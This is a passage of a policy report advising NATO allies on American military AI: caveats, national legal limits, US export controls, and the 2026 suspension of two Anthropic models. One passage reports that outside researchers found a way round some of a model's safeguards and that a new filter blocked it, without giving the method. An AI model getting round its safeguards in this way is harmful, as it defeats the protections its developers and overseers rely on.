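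Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads Allied Command Transformation, reportedly made a broader complaint in November that outdated security policies limit what allies can share. Sputnik's *NATO's Military AI Hindered by Outdated Security Rules* (2026) attributes this complaint to him, relaying a report by another publication, Rapporteur. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in NATO's troubles, so an official should find the original report before quoting Vandier. Lynch's remarks, which Defense News reported, are a safer source for much the same point.

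These rules also affect testing, because real reports are the best for comparing two countries' models but are often the hardest to release. The two sides may have to build a set of realistic reports that both can see.

Secrecy restrictions can also be mistaken for a procurement problem. If an American unit stops sending reports to an ally in the month that it changes models, the cause may be the new model or a change to the reports' secrecy label. The ally should check the release rules before it blames the supplier ban.

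### A common platform or open standards

Supporters want a common platform because members' existing systems are incompatible. Resilience Media's *NATO Deploys Palantir’s AI Warfighting Platform Amid Renewed Push for Interoperability* (2025) describes Maven as a shared foundation of "common, validated data" to which countries can add their own tools. If everyone uses one platform, engineers connect each data source only once, and staff in every headquarters see the same information.

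That argument is strong at the levels of connection and format, fairly good for shared meaning, and weaker for judgement. Maven can run several models, so two countries using it could choose different ones and get the same 36 disagreements as in the invented example. They could avoid this by using the same model and prompts, but then both would miss the same things, and a fault in the model or its withdrawal would affect both on the same day.

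Allies still need standards even with a common platform, because Maven has to exchange data with other systems. Germany and France have kept Maven out of their own forces, and partners outside NATO will bring their own systems.

Open standards let a country replace its supplier without asking its neighbours to do the same, which is the protection an ally needs if Washington bans a company or restricts an export. They would also help the European AI industry that ICDS favours to sell to NATO members. But a country can comply with every standard and still lack a useful command system. The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir’s War AI, NATO Says* reports that Vandier made a similar point in May, saying that European alternatives must prove they can deliver working systems quickly. The outlet is partisan, but the challenge is fair. He thought greater control over data and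 intellectual property was a more realistic short-term aim than full independence.

The slow upgrades to FMN also weaken the case for standards. A platform's owner can send every user a new version in weeks, while each country has to budget for a new standard. The existing standards would not have revealed the disagreement between the Polish and Dutch models either.

No public experiment compares the two approaches, so the claim that a common American platform improves interoperability rests mostly on how quickly NATO connected its own systems to Maven. That speed is good evidence about NATO's headquarters but much weaker evidence about 32 national forces, some of which will never use the platform. GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence*, which looks at NATO and the EU, describes unmanaged divergence between the two as a greater concern than competing approaches.

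An ally can use Maven and still require that everything it needs to send or receive also works through open standards, with a system that Palantir did not make. It can test this by disconnecting Maven for a day during an exercise and checking which reports still get through.

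## How to compare national limits on military use

Two allied systems can pass every technical test and still be unusable together, because one country's law may forbid its troops to act on the output of the other's model. NATO has dealt with such legal differences over older weapons for decades, so its existing practice is a good starting point for comparing national limits.

### How coalitions already handle different rules

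A country that sends troops to a NATO operation keeps the final say over them and tells the NATO commander what the troops may not do. These restrictions are called caveats. During the war in Afghanistan, Germany kept most of its troops in the north, so a commander short of soldiers in the south had to ask another ally. In the 2011 air campaign over Libya, allies stationed officers at the headquarters who could play a "red card" to refuse a target on behalf of their own country's aircraft. The commander could then offer the target to another country.

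It is harder to say how far troops may help an ally do something they may not do themselves. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which binds most European allies but not the United States, is unusually clear on this. Under Article 21, a Dutch officer may serve in an operation where American forces might drop cluster bombs. The officer may not use them, or expressly request them when the Dutch alone control the choice of munition.

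No treaty has an equivalent article for AI, so allies rely on the general rule about assistance, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001. A state is responsible if it knowingly helps another to break international law, provided the act would also be unlawful for the helper. The United States can't break a treaty it never joined, so an ally that helps it is usually not complicit under this rule. But the ally is still responsible for its own acts under the treaties it has joined.

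AI makes caveats harder to apply. An officer can see that a unit is in the wrong province or that an aircraft is carrying a cluster bomb, but a ranked list of targets looks the same whatever data went into it. Before a joint operation, an official can ask four questions about each AI system:

1. Does it summarise, rank, select or strike?
2. Would our own people supply its data, act on its output, or support somebody else who does?
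3. Which rule stands in the way, and is it a law or a policy?
4. Who can lift the restriction, and how quickly?

A minister may be able to waive a policy over the phone, but changing a constitution or leaving a treaty takes far longer than most operations can be delayed.

### Whose law makes a use "lawful"

An any-lawful-use clause in an American contract permits any use that is lawful under US law as the US government interprets it. US law includes the treaties the United States has ratified, so the clause does not set aside the law of war. But American courts seldom review military operations, so the government's interpretation usually prevails. The clause does not require the Pentagon to follow Danish law or a European human rights treaty.

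The principles for military AI that NATO's members agreed in 2021 commit them to following national and international law, including human rights law, "as applicable". This wording lets each government decide which obligations it has.

Governments can interpret even shared rules differently. In November 2025, CNN reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it believed American strikes on them broke international law. The US government called the report false. If the report was accurate, the two countries' systems were still connected, but British officials had stopped using them for that purpose.

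### What the texts require

The main American text is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It updates a directive first issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The table compares the American and NATO texts with national principles from the British defence ministry's 2022 AI policy, France's 2019 military AI strategy and the 2021 opinion of France's defence ethics committee.

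| | NATO | United States | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | AI applications in defence | Weapon systems with autonomous functions | AI across defence | AI across defence, with further limits on lethal weapons |
| Lawfulness | National and international law, "as applicable" | The law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement | British and international law | International law |
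| Responsibility | "Clear human responsibility" | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Human involvement that suits the context when a weapon selects and attacks targets | Sufficient human control; no fully autonomous lethal weapons |
| Reliability | Testing for defined uses throughout a system's life | Realistic tests before fielding, and more after changes | Evidence that the system is reliable, robust and secure | Legal review of new weapons |
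| Governability | People can disengage or deactivate a misbehaving system | The same, and a weapon that can't stay within its limits must stop or ask an operator | Defined means of human control throughout the system's life | The commander sets the limits of each mission |

NATO's other two principles, explainability and bias mitigation, have close equivalents in the American and British texts. The resemblance is not a coincidence, since the Pentagon adopted its AI principles in February 2020, a year and a half before NATO, and parts of the wording are almost identical.

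The biggest practical difference is which systems the policies cover. The American directive excludes cyber tools, unarmed vehicles and any system that is not a weapon system, so a program that analyses intelligence and suggests targets may fall outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Britain's policy already applies to such software, whether or not it is classed as a weapon.

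The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It doesn't ban such weapons, but three senior officials must approve one before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has chosen don't need this approval, even if software finds and prioritises the possible targets. Some supervised defences against incoming attacks are also exempt. In urgent cases the deputy secretary can waive the whole procedure, so an ally shouldn't assume that a particular American weapon has been through it.

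The approvals also affect how quickly the Pentagon can change a model. If a new algorithm takes an autonomous weapon substantially outside what the officials approved, the weapon needs both reviews again. The Pentagon may therefore be able to meet its goal of getting new models within 30 days of release for office software, but not for such a weapon.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* points out that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition. The Senate panel's bill would require human supervision, a way to intervene, a fail-safe for manual control, and records of how the system selected its targets. The records would be especially useful to an ally that has to explain a joint strike to its parliament.

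### Whether the Pentagon has revised the directive

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, with a deadline of 3 September 2026, and required a review every year after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending and called for tighter definitions. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026), dated 23 September, after the deadline, still described the senior review as a current requirement.

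The Pentagon does not appear to have published the revision of its 2023 text that NSPM-11 ordered within 90 days. It may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without releasing it, so outsiders can't tell what has changed, if anything. NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex by the same deadline, and outsiders can't tell whether it covers autonomous weapons. For now, an ally should work from the 2023 text and ask its American counterparts whether they are still using it.

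When a new version of the directive appears, the official should first check the phrase about human judgment, the list of exempt weapons and the two rounds of approval. The paragraph linking the directive to the Pentagon's AI principles also matters, because it contains most of what US and NATO policy have in common.

### Whether Washington has left NATO's consensus

ICDS argued in November 2026 that competition with China had led the United States to "cast aside many of the concerns" behind NATO's AI strategy. It sees a cultural gap, with Washington rejecting regulatory constraints and Europeans wanting AI adoption to be safe, transparent and accountable.

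The American texts don't go that far. NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to NATO's principle of governability. The memorandum also requires testing, and gave the Pentagon and intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard testing methods.

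The memorandum's treatment of command responsibility is limited, because it keeps commanders accountable only for obligations about free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and the privacy of American citizens. The directive partly fills this gap for autonomous weapons by requiring anyone who authorises, directs or operates one to follow the law of war.

ICDS could make a better case by citing what NSPM-11 removed. According to EPIC, the memorandum rescinded a Biden-era framework that banned some uses of AI, singled out others for extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. EPIC objects that NSPM-11 contains no such framework. But the memorandum ordered a replacement governance policy within 90 days, and an ally should ask to see that policy before deciding how much of the old framework is gone.

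A comparison of national limits also needs to consider whether the remaining rules are being carried out. In October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) summarizes the main findings. The responsible office had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, and 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were still incomplete in April. Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the GAO that other work had taken priority, including guidance on generative AI. The projects the GAO surveyed included target recognition. Officials admitted that projects don't always adhere closely to the guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed,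 report shows* (Eisner, 2026).

So ICDS overstates the break in the texts, but it has good reason to doubt what happens in practice. Its contrast with Europe is harder to check. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) examined faster buying in Ukraine, the United States and Britain and found it difficult to establish how states were applying their commitments. They recommend that governments turn principles into specifications, such as acceptable error rates and testing protocols. An ally would learn more from comparing those specifications with American test results than from comparing principles again.

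### Where allied obligations differ

Some differences between the United States and Europe are much older than NSPM-11. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, obliges a country to check whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break any international law that binds it. Every NATO member has joined the protocol except the United States and Turkey. The United States has reviewed its weapons since 1974, but Wood and Hamilton describe this as a matter of policy.

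Norway has to check a weapon against its own treaties even if the United States has approved it. Wood and Hamilton note that the American legal review, senior review and technical testing all draw on one body of evidence, and an ally such as Norway could ask for that evidence and reach its own verdict. It is debatable whether Article 36 covers software that only advises a commander, so two allies might disagree about whether a target-ranking program needs a review.

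Updates add to the work of review because even a small change in training can shift a model's behaviour, and testing the result can take longer than building the next version. Wood and Hamilton want legal and operational advisers to work inside defence companies so that review runs alongside development. The companies would decide whether to use these advisers. An ally that buys the finished American product would miss most of that process unless it also had advisers inside the company.

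Human rights law adds other duties, which vary by country. All NATO members except the United States and Canada are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, and its court has sometimes applied the convention to soldiers' actions abroad. The United States has long maintained that the main UN treaty on civil and political rights does not bind it outside its own territory.

In 2009 a German colonel in Afghanistan ordered an air strike near Kunduz, and American aircraft dropped the bombs, which killed civilians. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2021 that Germany had a duty to investigate the deaths and had met it. If the colonel had picked the target from a list generated by an American model, German investigators would have needed records of the model's inputs and outputs. An ally that can't get those records from Washington may be unable to meet its duty to investigate.

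Data protection rules for military use vary by country. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not cover national defence, so the limits come mostly from national law and human rights treaties. Germany's are unusually strict. Its constitutional court ruled in 2020 that the privacy of telecommunications protects even foreigners abroad from surveillance by the German foreign intelligence service. NSPM-11, by contrast, refers to the privacy of "American citizens", and EPIC criticises this wording for omitting noncitizens whom American law also protects.

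### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption covers private contractors as well as armies. It also covers a system run in Virginia if people in the EU use its output only for those purposes. The act therefore does not stop the Belgian army from using an American targeting model, and it gives Belgium no standard for judging one.

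The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If the Belgian army lends its system to the police to look for suspects, the act applies to that use, and the police must make sure the system complies. A company that markets one product to both armies and civilian agencies must comply as well. The exemption refers to AI systems rather than the general-purpose models inside them, so a developer that sells a frontier model to European businesses still has duties under the act for that model, even if an army is also a customer.

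The AI Act's exemption for defence does not remove any other law, so officials still have to check the weapons review, the human rights convention and the national rules on data.

### Targets ranked with data an ally could not collect

In this hypothetical case, an American system ranks 40 possible targets each morning for a joint air operation. It ranks 18 of them using only drone images and radar. For the other 22, it also uses phone-location records that American intelligence collected in bulk. One European ally supplies some of the aircraft, but its own law would have barred it from collecting those records.

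The system only suggests targets and an officer chooses among them, so the American directive would not require senior approval even if the software counted as part of a weapon. The AI Act doesn't apply. The ally has to decide under its own law and has six choices.

| Choice | Cost to the operation | What remains unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the whole list | None at first | Whether the ally is using a partner to get round its own law |
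| Confirm the 22 with its own drones | Time, and targets that move before the check | Whether a check is independent if phone data told the drone where to look |
| Ask for a list made without the phone data | A second run of the system, and probably fewer targets | Whether the Americans will reveal which sources they used |
| Refuse the 22 | American aircraft must take them, if any are in range | Whether the ally may refuel those aircraft |
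| Ask its own government for permission | Hours or days, unless a minister has delegated the decision | Whether the law allows exceptions |
| Leave the targeting team | The ally's aircraft and data | How the ally would then influence which targets the others strike |

Acting on the whole list carries the most legal risk. In another 2021 case, the European court accepted Britain's rules for receiving foreign intelligence but required safeguards to stop states from using partners to avoid their own limits. A standing request for the American list could look like an attempt to avoid those limits.

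Checking is safer but slow. If the ally has three drones that can each fly for ten hours a day, and each check takes two hours, the ally can check at most 15 targets a day. With the 18 it can already use, that makes 33 of the 40 if every check succeeds and no target moves. The Americans would have to deal with the other seven.

The ally's best first request is probably a list made without the phone data. It can then refuse any target missing from that list and, if its law permits, agree in advance to an exception for threats to soldiers' lives. The Americans would have to run the system again from the start rather than just delete the 22 targets from the existing list, because the phone data may also have affected how the system ranked the other 18. They can rerun it only if the system records which data it used for each target.

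## How to establish whether American law lets a model reach an ally

Even if an ally's own law permits it to use an American model, US export rules may bar the supplier from providing it. In June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all customers worldwide within hours. The Pentagon did not send the letter, and no defence contract required the withdrawal.

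An official checking a particular model can ask five questions, in this order.

| Question | What depends on the answer | Who is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Is the item military or dual-use? | Which department's rules apply, and how strict they are | The supplier; the State Department can rule if the supplier is unsure |
| Does a control list cover it? | Whether an ordinary allied buyer needs a licence | The supplier's export lawyers |
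| Who will receive it? | Whether a foreign branch, contractor or employee needs separate permission | The ally, which knows who works on its systems |
| Do the weights move, or only prompts and answers? | Whether there is an export at all | The supplier and any cloud company |
| Does an exemption apply? | Whether the supplier can do without a licence | Both sides, since both may have to qualify |

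The answers can change immediately, because the Commerce Department may impose a licence requirement by writing privately to a supplier. The official should also ask whether the supplier has received such a letter.

### Whether a customised model is a military item

The State Department regulates military items under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates dual-use items under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A supplier checks the State Department's munitions list first and turns to the EAR only if the item isn't on it.

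ITAR restricts allies much more than the EAR do. Almost every export needs a licence or a specific exemption, and an ITAR item remains controlled when it is built into a foreign product. If a German command system contained an ITAR item, Germany would need American consent before selling the system to Norway. The EAR usually cover a foreign-made product only if controlled American content makes up more than a quarter of its value.

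A Pentagon purchase does not by itself make a model a military item. Under ITAR, an item's intended use after export is not by itself a factor in classifying it. A Claude model that summarises reports for an American general can have the same export classification as one that drafts letters for an insurance company.

Whether a version customised for the Pentagon can go to an ally depends on what the developer changed. Lower refusal rates, which appear in the disputed OpenAI contract papers, don't match any obvious entry on the munitions list. The list does cover software directly related to the weapons on it, such as a model adapted to guide a missile. Training data also matters, because if a developer trains a model on controlled missile drawings and the model can reproduce them, anyone who receives the weights may also be receiving the drawings. The State Department does not appear to have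 published a ruling on how much a model must be able to reproduce before its weights count as controlled data.

The munitions list includes developmental electronic systems that the Pentagon funds, unless the contract identifies them as being for both civil and military applications. This is one of the few places where a procurement document could directly affect an item's export status. It is unclear whether a language model counts as an electronic system, but a developer that hopes to sell abroad still has good reason to get that wording into its contract, and an allied buyer can ask whether it is there.

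A supplier in doubt can ask the State Department for a ruling, called a commodity jurisdiction determination. The department consults the Pentagon and the Commerce Department before deciding, so the Pentagon can influence the result but doesn't control it.

### What AUKUS and foreign military sales would allow

If a customised model fell under ITAR, Britain and Australia would have the easiest route to it. Both belong to AUKUS, a defence partnership formed with the United States in 2021. Since September 2024, an ITAR exemption has let approved users in the three countries transfer military items among themselves without a licence, except for technologies on an excluded list. The British Ministry of Defence could receive the model this way if the supplier and every recipient were approved and the model was not on the excluded list. But the ministry could not use the exemption to pass the model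 on to NATO's headquarters in Belgium. Canada has its own, older exemption, and transfers to other NATO members would normally need a licence.

The alternative is a foreign military sale, in which the Pentagon buys the item from the company and sells it to the allied government. The supplier then needs no separate ITAR licence, although the State Department must approve the sale and the ally needs American consent to pass the item on. But an ally that wanted a Claude model this way would be asking the Pentagon to buy from a company it has excluded from its own contracts.

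### The control on model weights, and its removal

Most frontier models are sold as general-purpose products, so the EAR's own list matters more to a typical buyer. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which added entry 4E091 for model weights. The entry covered closed models, those with unpublished weights, if their training took 10²⁶ or more computational operations. It exempted closed models weaker than the best open model.

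Engineers estimate training operations by multiplying 6 by the number of parameters (the individual weights) and by the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. For a model with 10¹² parameters trained on 2 × 10¹³ tokens:

6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶

That model would have been 20% over the threshold. With 15 trillion training tokens instead of 20 trillion, the estimate would be 9 × 10²⁵ and the entry would not have applied. Many recent models also use only some of their parameters for each token. If this one used a tenth of them, the estimate for 20 trillion tokens would fall to 1.2 × 10²⁵. An allied buyer could rarely have made this calculation, because the leading American developers rarely publish their models' parameter or training token counts.

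The rule treated NATO members differently. It named 18 close partners for lighter treatment, including Britain, Germany and Norway but not Poland or the Baltic states. It could also apply to model weights produced outside the United States. According to Faegre Drinker, an American law firm, BIS added a "foreign direct product" rule for them. Such rules let Washington control a foreign-made item because American technology went into making it.

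Companies never had to comply with the rule. The GAO gives 15 May 2025 as the first compliance date, and the law firm Pillsbury says Commerce announced on 13 May that it planned to rescind the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, although some accounts treat the announcement as the repeal. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Readers looking for AI provisions in that document will need to search for "SI", because a presidential order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use.

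Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that entry 4E091 is no longer on the export control list. No entry now covers a model's weights merely because the model is large. A Dutch ministry can therefore normally receive the weights of an ordinary frontier model without a licence, if the developer is willing to share them.

Other controls still apply to weights that the developer hasn't published. A supplier can't send them to an embargoed country or a blacklisted company, or to anyone for uses such as building weapons of mass destruction. An older control on software for breaking into computers might cover a model that a developer has adapted for that purpose, although many sales to allies qualify for an exception.

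### The November rule on chips

The rule that removed the weights entry also tightened the controls on chips. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if a company's parent is headquartered there.

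"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses for chips. An Nvidia H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. A data centre can cross it after the chips arrive. If a Portuguese operator bought 1,000 H100s for local customers and later rented them all to a company from Shanghai, it would need an American licence for that change of use. Operators that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence or risk losing future chip exports.

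BIS also added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. None of these countries is in NATO, so the rule has little effect on an allied ministry that runs a model for its own staff. A ministry that rents space in a commercial data centre should still ask about the other tenants, because a dispute with Washington could delay the operator's next order of chips.

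The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. The release does not mention the Pentagon or its contracts.

### Who counts as a recipient

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the doctrine of the deemed export, under which an export can take place without anything crossing the American border. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a Spanish engineer who is not a permanent US resident, the law treats this as an export to Spain. The EAR use the engineer's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. ITAR counts every citizenship the person has ever held, so an engineer who gave up Russian nationality 20 years ago could be a problem under ITAR but not under the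 EAR.

A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another. If the Belgian army received controlled weights and sent a copy to a Turkish headquarters, Belgium would be re-exporting an American item and might need permission from the US government. American rules also cover transfers within a single country, such as from a ministry in Rome to a contractor in Turin, and the release of technology abroad to a national of a third country. A multinational headquarters can make several such transfers and releases in a day. The ally should list the nationalities of everyone who can reach the weights before asking the supplier what the licence covers.

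BIS can also require a licence for items that are not on any list. It does this by telling one company, in a confidential is-informed letter, that a certain export now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes how BIS has used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before publishing a broader rule. A foreign customer has no right to see the letter or to comment before it takes effect.

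Licence applications normally go to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that "is-informed" letters don't need those departments' formal sign-off, according to S&P Global (2026). The Pentagon therefore need not take part when Commerce acts by letter.

### Whether remote access is an export

Allies mostly use frontier models remotely. If the weights stay in Virginia while an officer in Oslo sends prompts and reads answers, it isn't obvious that the supplier has exported anything.

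For years the Commerce Department let companies give foreigners access to software on American servers, so long as the foreigners could not download it and did not receive code, a licence key or controlled technology. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that position to a January 2009 opinion on cloud computing. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the power to control it under existing law.

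In June 2026 Commerce treated access to a model as an export anyway. Harvard Law Review considers an argument Commerce might use to defend this. A rival can send a model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation, so access may eventually give away much of what the weights contain. But the EAR already exclude a similar case. Showing a finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from the program to something like its original source code.

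Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that Commerce might be trying to control. Controlling the weights is the easiest to justify, because they are the technology itself. Commerce may also be able to control particular answers if they contain information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. Controlling access as a whole is the hardest to justify, since most of what people ask a model has nothing to do with controlled items. Rozenshtein still considers the legal framework plausible on its face, unlike the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

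Commerce seems to have a weak case for requiring a licence for ordinary remote access to a model, and a fairly good one for its weights. Remote access is therefore less likely to need a licence, but it is easier to cut off. Installing the weights in an ally's own data centre is plainly an export, even if an American cloud company runs the machines, but the ally would still have its copy after a later order to cut off access. Remote access is more likely to need authorisation under ITAR, because helping a foreigner to use a military item can itself require it, wherever the item is.

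### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two models on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies through Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing models that are unusually good at finding software flaws. Fable 5 had the same underlying abilities with more safeguards, and anyone could buy it. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

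Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic and the administration disagree about how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the finding as narrow and says the flaws it exposed were minor and that other public models could find them too.

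Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The law firm Spencer Fane says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

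The order did not forbid Americans to use the models, but they lost access because Anthropic could not determine its customers' nationalities at short notice. A Canadian student in Boston counted as a foreign person, but her account would have looked the same to the company as her American flatmate's. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein pointed out that some of them might have been the people needed to fix the problem.

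Lutnick cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Bloomberg and Reuters both saw the letter. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, while Reuters reported that he cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Their accounts are consistent if he named the risk but offered no facts to support it. It is odd to require a licence for a Danish ministry because of a danger from Chinese intelligence. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds worldwide.

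More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the order. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice that the statute requires for emerging technologies, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order cancelled.

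### How the restrictions ended

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June, two weeks after issuing it. (Mayer Brown gives the same dates but describes the gap as one week.) Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, and to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic itself. The organisations included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted. The Dutch government, for example, still could not use Mythos 5, although a Dutch engineer at one of the American companies now could.

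On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists the three commitments in Lutnick's letter: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing present and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases, and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had examined the company's safeguards.

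Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change", or if Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so, offered no hearing or appeal, and did not promise customers notice. According to S&P Global, Kessler told Congress in July that the agency had "tools at our disposal" to restrict other developers' models too.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and said it strengthened the case for European AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) also mentions renewed efforts abroad to rely less on American technology. The phrase "kill switch" is accurate for remote access. A ministry that ran a Mistral model on its own servers would have kept it that Friday, but the model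 would have lacked the skill at finding flaws that made Mythos worth controlling. Axios reported that the withdrawal had weakened allies' cyber capabilities, so some allies felt the loss immediately.

### Whether the Pentagon dispute lay behind the order

The order came three months after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Just Security reported speculation that the government was targeting the company because of that dispute. The idea is worth taking seriously because Commerce did not restrict other companies' models, which Anthropic said could find the same flaws. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to do so. Defense Secretary Hegseth also publicly welcomed the order, writing that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

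Hegseth being pleased with the decision is poor evidence of who made it, since Lutnick signed the letter and another company's technical report came before it. Kessler said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He has an obvious interest in saying so, and there may be no outside record to check his claim against, because no other department had to review the letter.

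The terms on which Commerce lifted the order are more informative, because none of the three commitments concerns autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, the subjects of the contract dispute. The Pentagon's ban on the company also stayed in force after Commerce lifted its restrictions. If the administration was using export law to win the contract dispute, it gave up its leverage without getting what it wanted. The full commitments are not public, so a hidden concession is possible, but nothing Anthropic or the Pentagon did afterwards suggests one.

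OpenAI's experience also weakens the claim that only Anthropic was in trouble. OpenAI had an agreement with the Pentagon and no similar dispute with it, yet in late June it limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Anthropic instead received an order backed by criminal penalties. The bad relations of the spring may explain part of that difference, since officials who already distrusted Anthropic may have had less patience with its objections. No public document shows that the procurement dispute caused the order, and an ally should not treat a Pentagon ban as a sign that an export control will follow.

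### How allies got access before and after

Before June, allied access to Anthropic's strongest models depended mainly on Anthropic. It released an early version, Mythos Preview, to about 50 Glasswing partners in April 2026 and chose to keep the group small because of what the model could do. Britain also had access through its AI Security Institute, which helped to test Fable's safeguards before the release. From 9 to 12 June, any ally could buy Fable 5.

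After 30 June, Fable 5 was on general sale again, but Mythos 5 was still available only to selected users. Although the licence requirement no longer applied, Stanciuc reported that Washington was still deciding in July which European governments could have Mythos. Washington's influence presumably came from Anthropic's promise to cooperate on releases and from the knowledge that Lutnick could reimpose the requirement.

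NATO's announced access to OpenAI's models is through Daybreak, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has also used OpenAI's models. Under Commerce's traditional view, neither would have needed an American licence to use them remotely. An order worded like the June one would stop both from using them, because the EAR's definition of a foreign person includes international organisations and foreign governments.

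The American government can also influence who gets a model early without making an export decision. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order states that it does not make licensing compulsory. An ally that wants a new cyber model before the flaws the model finds are patched needs to be one of those partners, so it should make its case to both the developer and the American government before the release.

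## How to judge whether allied export controls will follow

An ally's export law controls what leaves that country. A new European rule on AI models could stop a French developer from selling to Turkey, or a German data centre from passing on its copy of an American model's weights. It would not affect an American model arriving in Brussels.

No allied government appears to require an export licence today just because a model is large or capable. Most could introduce that requirement, some quickly, and their power to do so doesn't depend on what the Pentagon buys.

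### What EU law can already do

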